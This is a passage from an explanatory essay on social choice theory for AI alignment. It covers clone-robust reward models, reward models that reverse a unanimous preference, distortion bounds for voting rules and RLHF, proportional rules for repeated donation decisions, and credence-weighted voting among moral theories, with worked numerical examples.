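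The other rules keep their winners here, but most of them are vulnerable to different copies. If the software adds a copy of *b*, and two of the five voters who ranked *b* first prefer the copy, plurality elects *a* with four first places to three for *b*. Copeland can also change its winners when there is a cycle. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, all three tie. Adding a copy of *c* ranked just below it gives *b* and *c* a second win each, so *a* no longer ties for first.

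A designer who wants a Condorcet rule that ignores copies can use the one Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed in *Split Cycle*, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects every option left undefeated. It can return several winners, so it needs a tie-breaker. The designer can also merge duplicates before the vote, which is easy for two delivery times at one pantry but much harder for a language model's rewordings of one answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of rewordings reflects how the developer sampled the responses as much as what people want.

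Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the clone property to reward models. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and barely changes the scores of the other responses. They proved that the standard method fails this test, as expected from its link to Borda.

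To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, suppose the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a fourth response at (0.9, 1), next to the third, the fourth gets 0.395 and the third keeps 0.025. Their total is 0.42, only slightly more than the third response had alone. The method then ranks responses by their average win rate, counting wins over low-weight responses for less. Procaccia and colleagues proved that it is robust to approximate clones.

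The proof assumes that people find it harder to choose between two responses the more similar they are. The outcome of the eleven-vote example depends heavily on this assumption. If voters split evenly between *a* and its copies, each copy adds 5.5 points to *a* and 5 to *b*, so ordinary Borda chooses *a* only once there are five copies. If the copies share one alternative's weight, *b* stays two points ahead however many there are. But if all eleven voters prefer *a* to *a′*, as in the table, and the two alternatives each get half of the original weight, *a* still wins by 20.25 points to 19.5, counting an alternative's comparison with itself as a tie. Weighting therefore protects well against rewordings but poorly against decoys, which are similar options that are slightly worse for everybody.

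Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used the language model gpt-4o-mini to write the answers and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art did once extra near-copies were added. Under the weighted method, the average scores hardly changed. The test used only one prompt and simulated people, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how often clones cause trouble in practice. The designer also has to choose the measure of similarity, and two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close on that measure but opposite in meaning.

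### A reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Reasonable people can dispute most of the properties above, but few would object to Arrow's Pareto condition, which requires the system to respect a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models, which multiply a response's features by coefficients and add up the results, can violate this condition.

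A small version of their construction has six responses with two features each. Of the voters, 60% weight the features by 1 and 3, and the other 40% weight them by −1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model that best fits all the voters' comparisons has coefficients of about 0.22 and 0.09, and the last column shows its scores.

| Response | Features | 60% camp | 40% camp | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
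| *x* | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| *x′* | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| *y* | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| *y′* | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| *z′* | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| *z* | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both camps prefer *z′* to *z*, but the model scores *z* higher. Most of the comparisons are between the *x*, *y* and *z* pairs, where the majority favours responses with a higher first feature. Fitting these comparisons requires a positive first coefficient, which lowers the score of *z′* relative to *z*. The single unanimous comparison has too little influence to change this. The model also fails a majority test, since 60% of voters submitted the same complete ranking and the model returned a different one.

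Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with a very broad class of training objectives, including the standard one, even when the data include everyone's full ranking. Training on majority preferences instead of individual ones ensures that the method passes the majority test, but it can still violate unanimity. They showed that no linear method that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity. The Kemeny rule also violates unanimity when it is restricted to rankings that a linear model can produce.

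They did find a method that passes both tests. For first place, it considers the responses that some set of coefficients can rank first and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. It fills each later place the same way, always ruling out rankings that contradict a unanimous preference. A computer can do this quickly by linear programming. The method is also monotonic for winners, but it isn't consistent across electorates. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead allows each response its own correction to the linear score and looks for the smallest corrections that restore the properties.

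All of this is theoretical, as Ge and colleagues stress, and large groups are rarely unanimous. The result is still a reason for caution with any system that fits a simple model to votes before counting them. A developer can easily check for this problem by listing the pairs on which all or nearly all annotators agreed and counting how many the trained model reverses.

### Measuring the welfare a rule can lose

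A list of properties gives no idea of how much a bad decision costs. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of this in 2006, which they called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) survey the results in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Each voter *i* has a utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every alternative *x*, and the welfare of *x* is the sum over voters:

*W*(*x*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*)

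The utilitarian distortion of a rule *f* is the largest possible value of

(highest *W*(*x*) of any alternative) / *W*(*f*'s winner)

over all profiles and all utilities that match the rankings. Some normalisation is necessary, such as making each voter's utilities add up to 1. Otherwise one voter with enormous utilities could make almost any decision look terrible.

Here is one set of utilities that fits the eleven votes:

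| Voters | Ranking | Utility of *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | Total | 6.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

With these utilities, *b* is best. Choosing the Condorcet winner *a* instead reduces welfare by a factor of 8.2/6.6, or 1.24, and choosing *c* reduces it by a factor of 3.15.

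A designer can't infer these numbers from the rankings alone, so a cautious one would look at the worst case. Suppose every voter's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, while the middle value can vary. The best option can then provide up to 2.25 times as much welfare as *a*. This happens if the four voters who rank *a* first like *b* just as much and nobody else gets anything from *a*. The corresponding limits are 1.6 for *b* and 4.5 for *c*. If each voter's utilities add up to 1 instead, the worst cases are 4.75 for *a* and 4 for *b*. Under both normalisations, *b* is the safer choice on these ballots.

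Over all profiles, the results are much worse. With *m* alternatives, at least 1/*m* of voters rank the plurality winner first, and if each voter's utilities add up to 1, a voter's first choice is worth at least 1/*m* to them. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*². No alternative can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most *m*². No deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

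Borda and Copeland have no limit at all. Take three voters with the rankings

- *x*, *w*, *y*, *z*
- *y*, *w*, *z*, *x*
- *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*

Here *w* wins the Borda count with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, and it beats each of them head to head by 2 to 1. But if each voter cares only about their first choice, *w* has a total utility of 0 and the others have 1 each. Plurality would pick one of those three. On these ballots, plurality's loss cannot exceed a factor of about 6.3, because one voter ranks its winner first.

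### Voters and options in one space

Metric distortion replaces utilities with distances. Each voter and each alternative has a position in some space, voters rank alternatives from nearest to furthest, and the cost of an alternative is its average distance from the voters:

*C*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*(*i*, *x*)

The metric distortion of *f* is the largest possible ratio of *C*(*f*'s winner) to the lowest *C*(*x*). The designer never learns the positions. The only restriction on distances is the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. This limits how much voters' strengths of preference can differ, since two voters who are both close to *b* must be at similar distances from *a*.

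With two alternatives and evenly divided voters, no rule that avoids lotteries can guarantee a factor below 3. Suppose the rule picks *a*, which is one mile from *b*. The voters who prefer *a* may live halfway between the two, and the others may live at *b*. The average distance to *a* is then 3/4 of a mile, three times the average distance of 1/4 of a mile to *b*.

Copeland never exceeds a factor of 5, and a Condorcet winner never exceeds 3, so choosing *a* on the eleven votes is fairly safe by this measure. As Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, researchers needed several years and new rules to guarantee a factor of 3 or less in every profile. The simplest such rule is Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point per first place, and voters take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among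 those with points left. The last one with a point wins. The order of turns can change the winner. On the eleven votes, *b* wins if the groups act in the order of the table, but *a* wins if the three *b*, *c*, *a* voters go first, then the *b*, *a*, *c* voters, then the *a*, *b*, *c* voters. Lottery rules can lower the factor to about 2.12.

| Rule | Utilitarian distortion | Metric distortion | Utilitarian distortion with noisy votes |
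|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | of order *m*² | grows in proportion to *m* | at least about min(*e*^*β*, *m*)/2 − 1 |
| Borda | no limit | grows in proportion to *m* | at most *β*(1 + *e*^−*β*)/(1 − *e*^−*β*) |
| Copeland | no limit | 5 | same limit as Borda |
| Plurality Veto | of order *m*² for a variant that first removes alternatives with few first places | 3 | at least (*β* ln *m*)/6 |

The metric distortion of instant run-off grows with the number of candidates *m*, at a rate somewhere between √(log *m*) and log *m*. The distortion of approval voting has no upper limit, because voters may set any threshold for approving a candidate.

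### What noise reveals about strength of preference

The last column of the table comes from Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. They assume that voters rank alternatives by the Plackett–Luce model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a very large electorate. A voter ranks *x* above *y* with probability

σ(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a higher *β* means less noise. With *β* = 5, a voter who gives *x* a utility of 1 and *y* a utility of 0 ranks *x* higher 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, the figure is 73%.

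Noise helps because indifferent voters rank the alternatives differently from one another. In the example with *w*, a large group of voters who cared only about their first choice would order the other three at random. They would not all put *w* second, so *w* would lose to every other alternative. A compromise that voters consistently rank second must therefore have some real value to them, whereas in the classical worst case it has none.

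With 100 alternatives and *β* = 5, Borda and Copeland lose at most a factor of 5.1, while plurality can lose a factor of about 49. The result is less decisive against Plurality Veto, whose lower bound at this noise level exceeds Borda's upper bound only when there are more than about 440 alternatives. For distances, *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) similarly finds that Borda's distortion stops growing with the number of alternatives once votes are noisy enough.

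These guarantees depend on people being less consistent when they care less, which is not true of someone who applies a rigid rule to a trivial matter. The Pittsburgh virtual democracy models also ranked organisations by their fitted scores with no randomness, so a tiny difference in score determined the order as reliably as a large one. The guarantee for noisy votes does not cover such ballots.

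### Distortion in training language models

Developers who train language models on comparisons also lose information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained model's responses. They assume that each user's comparisons follow a personal Bradley–Terry model.

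Some loss is unavoidable when a developer has only the win rates. Suppose *β* is 5, 32% of users give response *x* a utility of 1 and *y* a utility of 0, and the other 68% give *x* 0 and *y* 0.2. Each response wins about half of the comparisons, but *x* has an average utility of 0.32 and *y* only 0.14. Swapping *x* and *y* gives a second population in which the win rates are still about half but *y* is the better response. The developer cannot tell the two populations apart, and picking the wrong response cuts average utility by more than half.

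Gölz and colleagues proved that, with many responses, every method that uses one comparison per user has a distortion of at least about *β*/2. A method based on a lottery rule achieves this. The standard method, which amounts to Borda, has a distortion of at least about *β* when *β* is large, and Alipour and Goyal's upper limit is not much higher. The standard method's distortion is therefore up to twice as high as necessary, which is tolerable given its simplicity.

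That comparison leaves out a limit that developers set in practice on how far training may shift the model's probabilities for different responses. The limit keeps the model close to the original one, so that it continues to write fluent text. The sizes of the fitted scores then matter as well as their order, because they determine how the permitted change is divided among the responses. Gölz and colleagues proved that, under such a limit, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with *β*, and that no function of *β* bounds it if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. The lottery method keeps its guarantee of about *β*/2. A developer who relies on the Borda result should therefore check whether it still holds for the full training process.

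### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

Plurality has the same entries as Borda in the table of properties and fails the Condorcet test that Copeland passes, yet classical utilitarian distortion ranks it far above both. One reason is that each property is a pass-or-fail test, so a failure that raises welfare counts the same as one that leaves everyone much worse off. For example, Borda fails Condorcet consistency on the eleven votes, but with the utilities given above, this failure raises total welfare from 6.6 to 8.2.

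Distortion measures the size of a loss but depends heavily on which utilities the analyst allows. When utilities must add up to 1, only a first place guarantees that an alternative has any value, so the measure favours a rule that counts only first places. Under the triangle inequality, head-to-head wins are evidence of value, which favours Copeland. Under a noise model, every position is evidence of value, which favours Copeland and Borda. Alipour and Goyal take their result as a sign that distortion matches common sense about voting when the model of voters is realistic. That is plausible for Borda and Copeland, but a designer who doubts the noise model has no reason to prefer the new ranking to the old one.

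The two approaches sometimes support each other. Peters (2023) showed in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* that the rules with the best metric distortion are closely related to an older property, the proportional veto core. Under this property, a group of voters can block a share of the alternatives that matches its share of the votes.

### Doubts about worst cases and about sums

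A worst case may be very unlikely. On the eleven votes, suppose each voter's favourite is worth 1, the last choice 0, and the middle one a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1. Then *b* has a higher total than *a* about 89% of the time, and *c* never has the highest. The worst-case figures of 2.25 and 1.6 also favour *b*, but they depend on extreme utilities that would hardly ever occur. In the example with *w*, judging by the worst case rules out a compromise that most people would consider sensible.

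Cai and colleagues defend judging rules by their worst case without claiming that voters really occupy points in a space. They argue that a rule that does well for every possible set of distances is unlikely to behave unreasonably in general. This is a good reason to reject a rule with a terrible bound when a similar rule has a good one, but a weak reason to prefer a factor of 3 to a factor of 5, because the profiles that produce those numbers may look nothing like real votes on food donations. A designer who can ask a sample of voters for numerical ratings would learn more by measuring the average loss under each rule.

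The other doubt is whether total welfare is the right target. Adding utilities makes sense only if one person's 0.8 means the same as another's. Even then, a sum ignores who gets what. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the first response, which many people would choose as fairer. In the eleven-vote example, *b* has the highest total but leaves two voters with nothing.

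A theorem cited by Cai and colleagues gives a partial answer for metric distortion. If a rule is within a factor of *D* of the best average distance, it is also within a factor of *D* + 2 of the best result on a wide class of other measures, including the distance of the worst-off voter. Copeland has a metric distortion of 5, so it is within a factor of 7 of the best result for that voter. There is no similar result for utilitarian distortion.

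More detailed ballots would help with both problems. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks identical to one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, in certain linear models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of voter exist and how common each is. A designer could then aim for total welfare, the welfare of the worst-off, or something in between. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel, and software can record it without extra questions.

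## Protecting minorities over many decisions

Losing one close vote is a minor grievance, but an automated system may hold thousands of votes among the same people. If the eleven voters split 6 to 5 on every donation, with the same six always preferring the same kind of pantry, the other five can lose every time despite casting 45% of the votes.

Suppose ten voters guide a system through ten donations, each a choice between a nearby pantry and a needier one further away. Six voters always approve the nearby pantry, and four always approve the needier one. With two options, all seven ranking rules amount to majority voting, so the nearby pantry gets all ten donations. A proportional rule gives six donations to the nearby pantry and four to the needier one, but total approvals fall from 60 to 52 because each donation to the needier pantry has four approvals instead of six.

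### What a minority gets from averaging

Averaging the voters' models, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars, gives a minority some influence because its coefficients shift the average towards its view. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated the size of this influence. In their model, a minority makes up a share *α* of the population, and everyone within a group has the same coefficients. They treat each group's coefficients as an arrow of length 1 and assume that the options' features are spread evenly in all directions. The fraction of pairs of options on which two groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

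Their measure of fairness is the share of disputed cases that the minority wins. With honest reports, this is

(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

The formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
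| 150° | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 11% | 2% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. A 40% minority wins a dispute only if the gap between its scores for the two options is more than 1.5 times the majority's gap. When the groups are nearly opposite, their gaps are almost equal in every case, so the minority rarely wins.

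Still, a majority vote on each pair would give the minority nothing at any angle, so averaging treats a minority better if everyone is honest.

### What happens when groups exaggerate

Suppose the 60% majority cares only about short drives and the minority only about poverty. Their coefficients for short drives and poverty are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both groups report honestly, the average is (0.6, 0.4), and the minority wins 37% of disputes. But the majority can report (0.75, −0.67), as if it disliked serving poor areas. The average is then about (0.45, 0), and poverty has no effect on the decision.

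Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always find a report that makes the average point exactly its way, whatever the minority reports. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group could improve by changing its own. One exists only if the angle between the groups is less than

180° − arcsin(*α*/(1 − *α*))

which is about 138° for a 40% minority. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputes. At wider angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the result never settles.

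In the model, people report coefficients directly and know what the other group wants. A driver who chose between pairs of trips instead could tell the same lie by picking the richer neighbourhood whenever the two trips were about equally long. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate if they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine website were unlikely to know either, but members of a small panel that meets regularly might know both.

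Feffer and colleagues also considered replacing the average with a median. In their two-group model, taking the median of each coefficient gives voters no reason to lie. However, more than half the voters submit the majority's coefficients, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all the voters' coefficient vectors, is still open to manipulation in general.

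Random dictatorship does better on both counts, since nobody gains by lying and the minority's expected share of disputes won equals its share of the population. Drawing a new voter for each case weakens the usual complaint that the method leaves too much to chance, because the results average out over many cases. Over 1,000 disputes, a 40% minority would almost certainly win between 350 and 450. If the system instead draws one voter to decide every case, the minority wins either all of them or none.

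### Defining a fair share of decisions

A designer can also get proportional results without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies systems in which voters approve options in each of a series of rounds. A group agrees in a round if there is at least one option that all its members approve. The basic requirement is that a group that agrees in every round should get at least the same share of the decisions as its share of the voters, rounded down. A stronger version covers groups that agree only some of the time. For example, if 40% of voters agree on half of 100 donations, they should get at least 20 of the decisions. The requirement applies to every possible set of voters, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

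Proportionality conditions differ in what they count as a group "getting" a decision. Suppose that two of four voters both approve *a* in all eight rounds, but one also approves *b* and the other *c*. As half the electorate, they should get four decisions. If the rule picks *b* twice and *c* twice, at least one of them approves each of those four decisions, which satisfies proportional justified representation. Yet each of the two approves only two decisions. Extended justified representation rules this out by requiring that at least one member of the group personally approve four.

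Simply giving people more weight each time they lose can leave a small group with far less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose three groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the voters always want different pantries, and each voter's weight is one plus the number of times that voter has lost. In the long run, the groups win about 61%, 35% and 3% of the decisions. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) cites a proof by Lackner and Maly that no rule that bases weights only on the number of past losses is always proportional, even when preferences never change.

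### Sequential Phragmén on the ten votes

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a better method in 1894 for electing members of parliament, and Lackner and Maly adapted it to repeated decisions. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve the chosen option. Voters who have often got their way carry a heavy load, and the rule favours options whose supporters carry a light one. For each option *c*, it calculates

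*s*(*c*) = minimum over groups *S* of *c*'s supporters of (1 + total load already on *S*) / |*S*|

and picks the option with the lowest value. Each voter in the minimising group then has a load of *s*(*c*). Supporters who already carry more than that take no extra load.

With ten voters and ties going to the nearby pantry, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | *s* for the nearby pantry | *s* for the needier pantry | Winner |
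|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | nearby |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | needier |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | nearby |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nearby |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | needier |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | nearby |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | needier |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | nearby |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | nearby |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | needier |

The minority gets four donations, spread over the ten rounds. A short argument shows why it could not have got only three:

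1. With three wins, the four minority voters would carry a total load of at most 3. They could always take on one more decision at a level of at most (3 + 1)/4 = 1 each.
2. The rule never picks an option with a higher value than another available option. No majority voter would therefore carry more than 1, and the six of them would carry at most 6.
3. But the majority would have won seven rounds and would have to carry a load of 7, which is a contradiction.

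The rule also favors compromise options. Suppose a third pantry, which all ten voters approve, becomes available in round 4. Its value is (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4, lower than the other two pantries' 0.5, so it wins.

Chandak and colleagues proved that sequential Phragmén satisfies proportional justified representation, including for groups that agree only in some rounds. It sometimes fails extended justified representation. In one of their examples, six of ten voters approve the same option in all ten rounds and should get six decisions, but each of them approves only five of the rule's choices.

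Small groups may also have to wait a long time. A lone dissenter among twenty voters gets nothing until round 20. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) also found in simulations that smaller minorities waited longer under several such rules. Twenty rounds take a few hours at 100 donations a day, but twenty years in a university department that hires one person a year.

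Voters can exploit the rule by hiding their support for a popular option. Suppose everyone approves the same pantry in round 1, but the four minority voters pretend to approve only a different one. The popular pantry still wins, and the six majority voters carry its whole load. Over the next nine rounds, the minority wins four times instead of three. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can prevent every lie. But *Online Temporal Voting* (2026), which lists virtual democracy among its applications, reports that a weaker form of protection against lying is always possible and that a fully protected rule can be fair in the limit.

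### Rules that need to know what is coming

Sequential Phragmén uses only past and current votes. Two other rules in Chandak and colleagues' work give stronger guarantees to some groups but need more information.

The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of rounds, *T*, in advance. Each of the *n* voters starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs *n*/*T*. In each round, the rule looks at the options whose supporters can pay for them and picks the one with the smallest maximum payment per person. In the ten-voter example, a decision costs 1, so the majority pays 1/6 each and the minority would pay 1/4 each. The nearby pantry wins the first six rounds, which use up its supporters' budgets, and the needier pantry wins the last four.

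The final totals are proportional, but the minority has to wait. With 1,000 donations, the nearby pantry would get the first 600. If the charity replaced the software halfway through, the minority would receive nothing. The method satisfies extended justified representation for groups that agree in every round, but can violate it for groups that agree only in the early rounds.

Proportional Approval Voting needs all the votes in advance. It chooses the series of decisions that maximises

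Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*U*ᵢ)

where *U*ᵢ is the number of decisions that voter *i* approves. A voter's first win therefore adds 1 to the score, while the tenth adds only 0.1. In the example, moving from five to six wins for the nearby pantry adds 6 × 1/6 = 1 and removes 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. A seventh win would add 6/7 and remove 1, so the rule stops at six.

This rule fully satisfies extended justified representation, which no rule can do without access to future votes. Finding the best series of decisions can take a very long time, but a faster version that improves the series one decision at a time has the same guarantee. A charity could use it to plan a week of scheduled deliveries, but not to respond to calls as they come in.

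### Tests on moral dilemmas and elections

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine answers. Each visitor had answered too few questions to train an accurate personal model, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as a voter. They created 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each, and in each round every country approved the alternative its model ranked first. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 answers from each country.

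The combined model and ordinary approval voting chose the same alternative in 84% of rounds. Both gave much less equal results than the proportional rules and left the least satisfied quarter of countries worse off. Training on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not give them equal influence on the decisions.

The researchers deliberately chose alternatives on which the models disagreed. On randomly chosen alternatives, the countries mostly wanted the same thing, so the experiment does not show how often minorities would lose in practice. It also gave every country equal weight regardless of size and treated each as having a single opinion.

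The majority may lose little when minorities are protected. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to votes from US elections, including 41 districts in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 contests each. Proportional Approval Voting made voters' satisfaction more equal than choosing the most popular option in each contest did, and average satisfaction hardly fell. In those elections, the voters who sided with each other changed from one contest to the next, unlike in the ten-voter example, where the two groups were fixed.

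### A fixed formula that gives minorities a share

All these proportional rules change their decisions in response to other rounds. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed list of coefficients could be proportional too. They replaced the ordinary average with the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows. With two groups, it divides the angle between their arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes. A 40% minority therefore wins 40% of disputes by Feffer and colleagues' measure, however strongly the groups disagree.

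Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, the angular mean is never more than (1 − *α*) × 180° from the arrow of a group with share *α*. If features are spread evenly in all directions, that group agrees with the formula on at least a share *α* of all pairs in the long run.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it counts pairs on which everyone agrees anyway. It also applies separately to each set of voters with identical coefficients. If a 40% minority consists of forty people with slightly different views, the theorem guarantees each of them agreement on only 1% of pairs.

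Tests on real preferences show how weak this guarantee can be. Baharav and colleagues used models of 137 Moral Machine users, 404 people who judged kidney allocations and 19 participants in the food donation study. Every rule they tested, including ordinary averaging, easily gave each person the required share. But in the kidney data, where the required share was 1/404, the person who agreed least with the ordinary average agreed with it on only about a third of pairs. That is about 134 times the required share, but less agreement than a coin toss would be expected to produce.

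The rules differed more when the researchers kept only the two features on which people disagreed most. The table shows the lowest ratio of actual to required agreement among the voters, so a value below 1 means at least one voter got less than required.

| Data, reduced to two features | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
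| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Proportional Sequential Borda, which did best, fills a ranking one place at a time. It gives each place to the Borda winner, then reduces the weight of the voters who contributed to that win. It could suit software that shows a dispatcher a list, like the Pittsburgh system, because a minority would get some of its preferred pantries onto each list.

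### Should like cases get like decisions?

Suppose donations on Monday and Tuesday present the same choice between a nearby pantry and a needier one, and the pantries' features are the same on both days. Sequential Phragmén may choose the nearby pantry on Monday and the needier one on Tuesday because the minority lost on Monday. Staff at the nearby pantry could object that nothing about their pantry had changed.

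The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a similar problem in *Law's Empire* (1986). A parliament divided over abortion could ban it only for women born in even-numbered years. Each side would get part of what it wanted, but most people would reject the law because no principle justifies treating the two groups of women differently.

This objection is strong when a decision is final for the person it affects. If a car's brakes fail, a pedestrian's survival should not depend on which voters got their way in the last crash. The objection is weaker for food donations, because the same pantries return and can take turns. The donation systems in Pittsburgh and Indiana already take into account what each recipient has received. Phragmén's loads differ from that history because they concern voters' satisfaction rather than recipients' needs. The case for using loads is therefore better when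 the voters represent the people who receive the food than when they are bystanders.

A fixed formula such as the angular mean avoids the objection because it always treats identical cases the same way. But it can achieve proportionality on poor grounds. Suppose 60% of voters care only about favouring large organisations and 40% only about favouring small ones. Any arrow between these two opposites must point partly towards some feature that neither group cares about. The angular mean gives that feature a weight of 0.95 and size a weight of only 0.31. It therefore decides most disputes on a feature that no voter considers relevant, so taking turns openly may be easier to defend.

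### Minority views that may deserve no share

Suppose 10% of voters want to keep food away from neighbourhoods with many immigrants. They would normally lose every majority vote, but a proportional rule could let them decide one donation in ten, because the axioms count approvals regardless of voters' reasons.

Hard constraints, which Greene and colleagues proposed for voting systems in general, are the most direct protection. The designer can remove discriminatory options before the vote and leave ethnicity out of the models. These measures are only partly effective, because a model can learn the same prejudice from a postcode. The designer would also need to check whether any group's approvals closely track an excluded feature.

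Majority voting is not a reliable safeguard either, because it would let a prejudiced majority decide every donation. Constraints are necessary under both kinds of rule, but gaps in them do more harm under a proportional rule when the prejudiced group is small. A majority may also use constraints to silence ordinary disagreement, for example by declaring that concern about long drives is selfish. A charity can reduce this risk by fixing the constraints before it knows how the panel will split and by requiring a reason for each constraint that does not depend on how many people hold the view.

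## Voting among moral theories

A designer can also give the votes to moral theories instead of people. Each theory's weight is its credence, the designer's degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1, so a theory doesn't gain weight just because many people hold it. Baum and Slavkovik call this uncertainty aggregation, as distinct from social aggregation.

Suppose four theories rank the three pantries as the eleven voters did, with credences that match the numbers of voters.

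| Theory | Credence | Ranking | Value of *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/11 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/11 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/11 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2/11 | *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The values are the utilities used earlier to measure lost welfare. Philosophers call them choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for an option are according to a theory. Some of the methods below use only the rankings.

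### From one favourite theory to a Borda count

My Favourite Theory, the simplest method, follows the theory with the highest credence. Here that is Theory 1, so the food goes to *a*. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, would have to act as an egoist. In the example, splitting Theory 1 into two equal versions would make Theory 3 the favourite and give the food to *b*.

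My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible. If each theory permits only its top option, *b* wins by 5/11 to 4/11, as it did under plurality. But this method ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing her dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right:

- Only human welfare counts (40%), which permits only the pork pie.
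- The welfare of pigs counts too, but not that of clams (30%), which permits only the linguine with clams.
- All animals count (10%), which permits only the lentil curry.
- Eating pork is always wrong (20%), which permits the clams or the curry.

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie and My Favourite Option picks the clams. Yet the curry seems the sensible choice, because it is not seriously objectionable under any of the four views.

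William MacAskill argued for using each theory's whole ranking in "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem" (2016), which became a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. His rule is a Borda count weighted by credence:

*B*(*x*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ · (number of options that theory *i* ranks below *x*)

Here *c*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. The scores are the earlier Borda totals divided by 11, so *b* gets the food.

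MacAskill prefers this to Condorcet rules because they fail the participation property when it is applied to credences instead of voters. In this form, the property requires that more credence in a theory never lead to a decision that is worse according to that theory.

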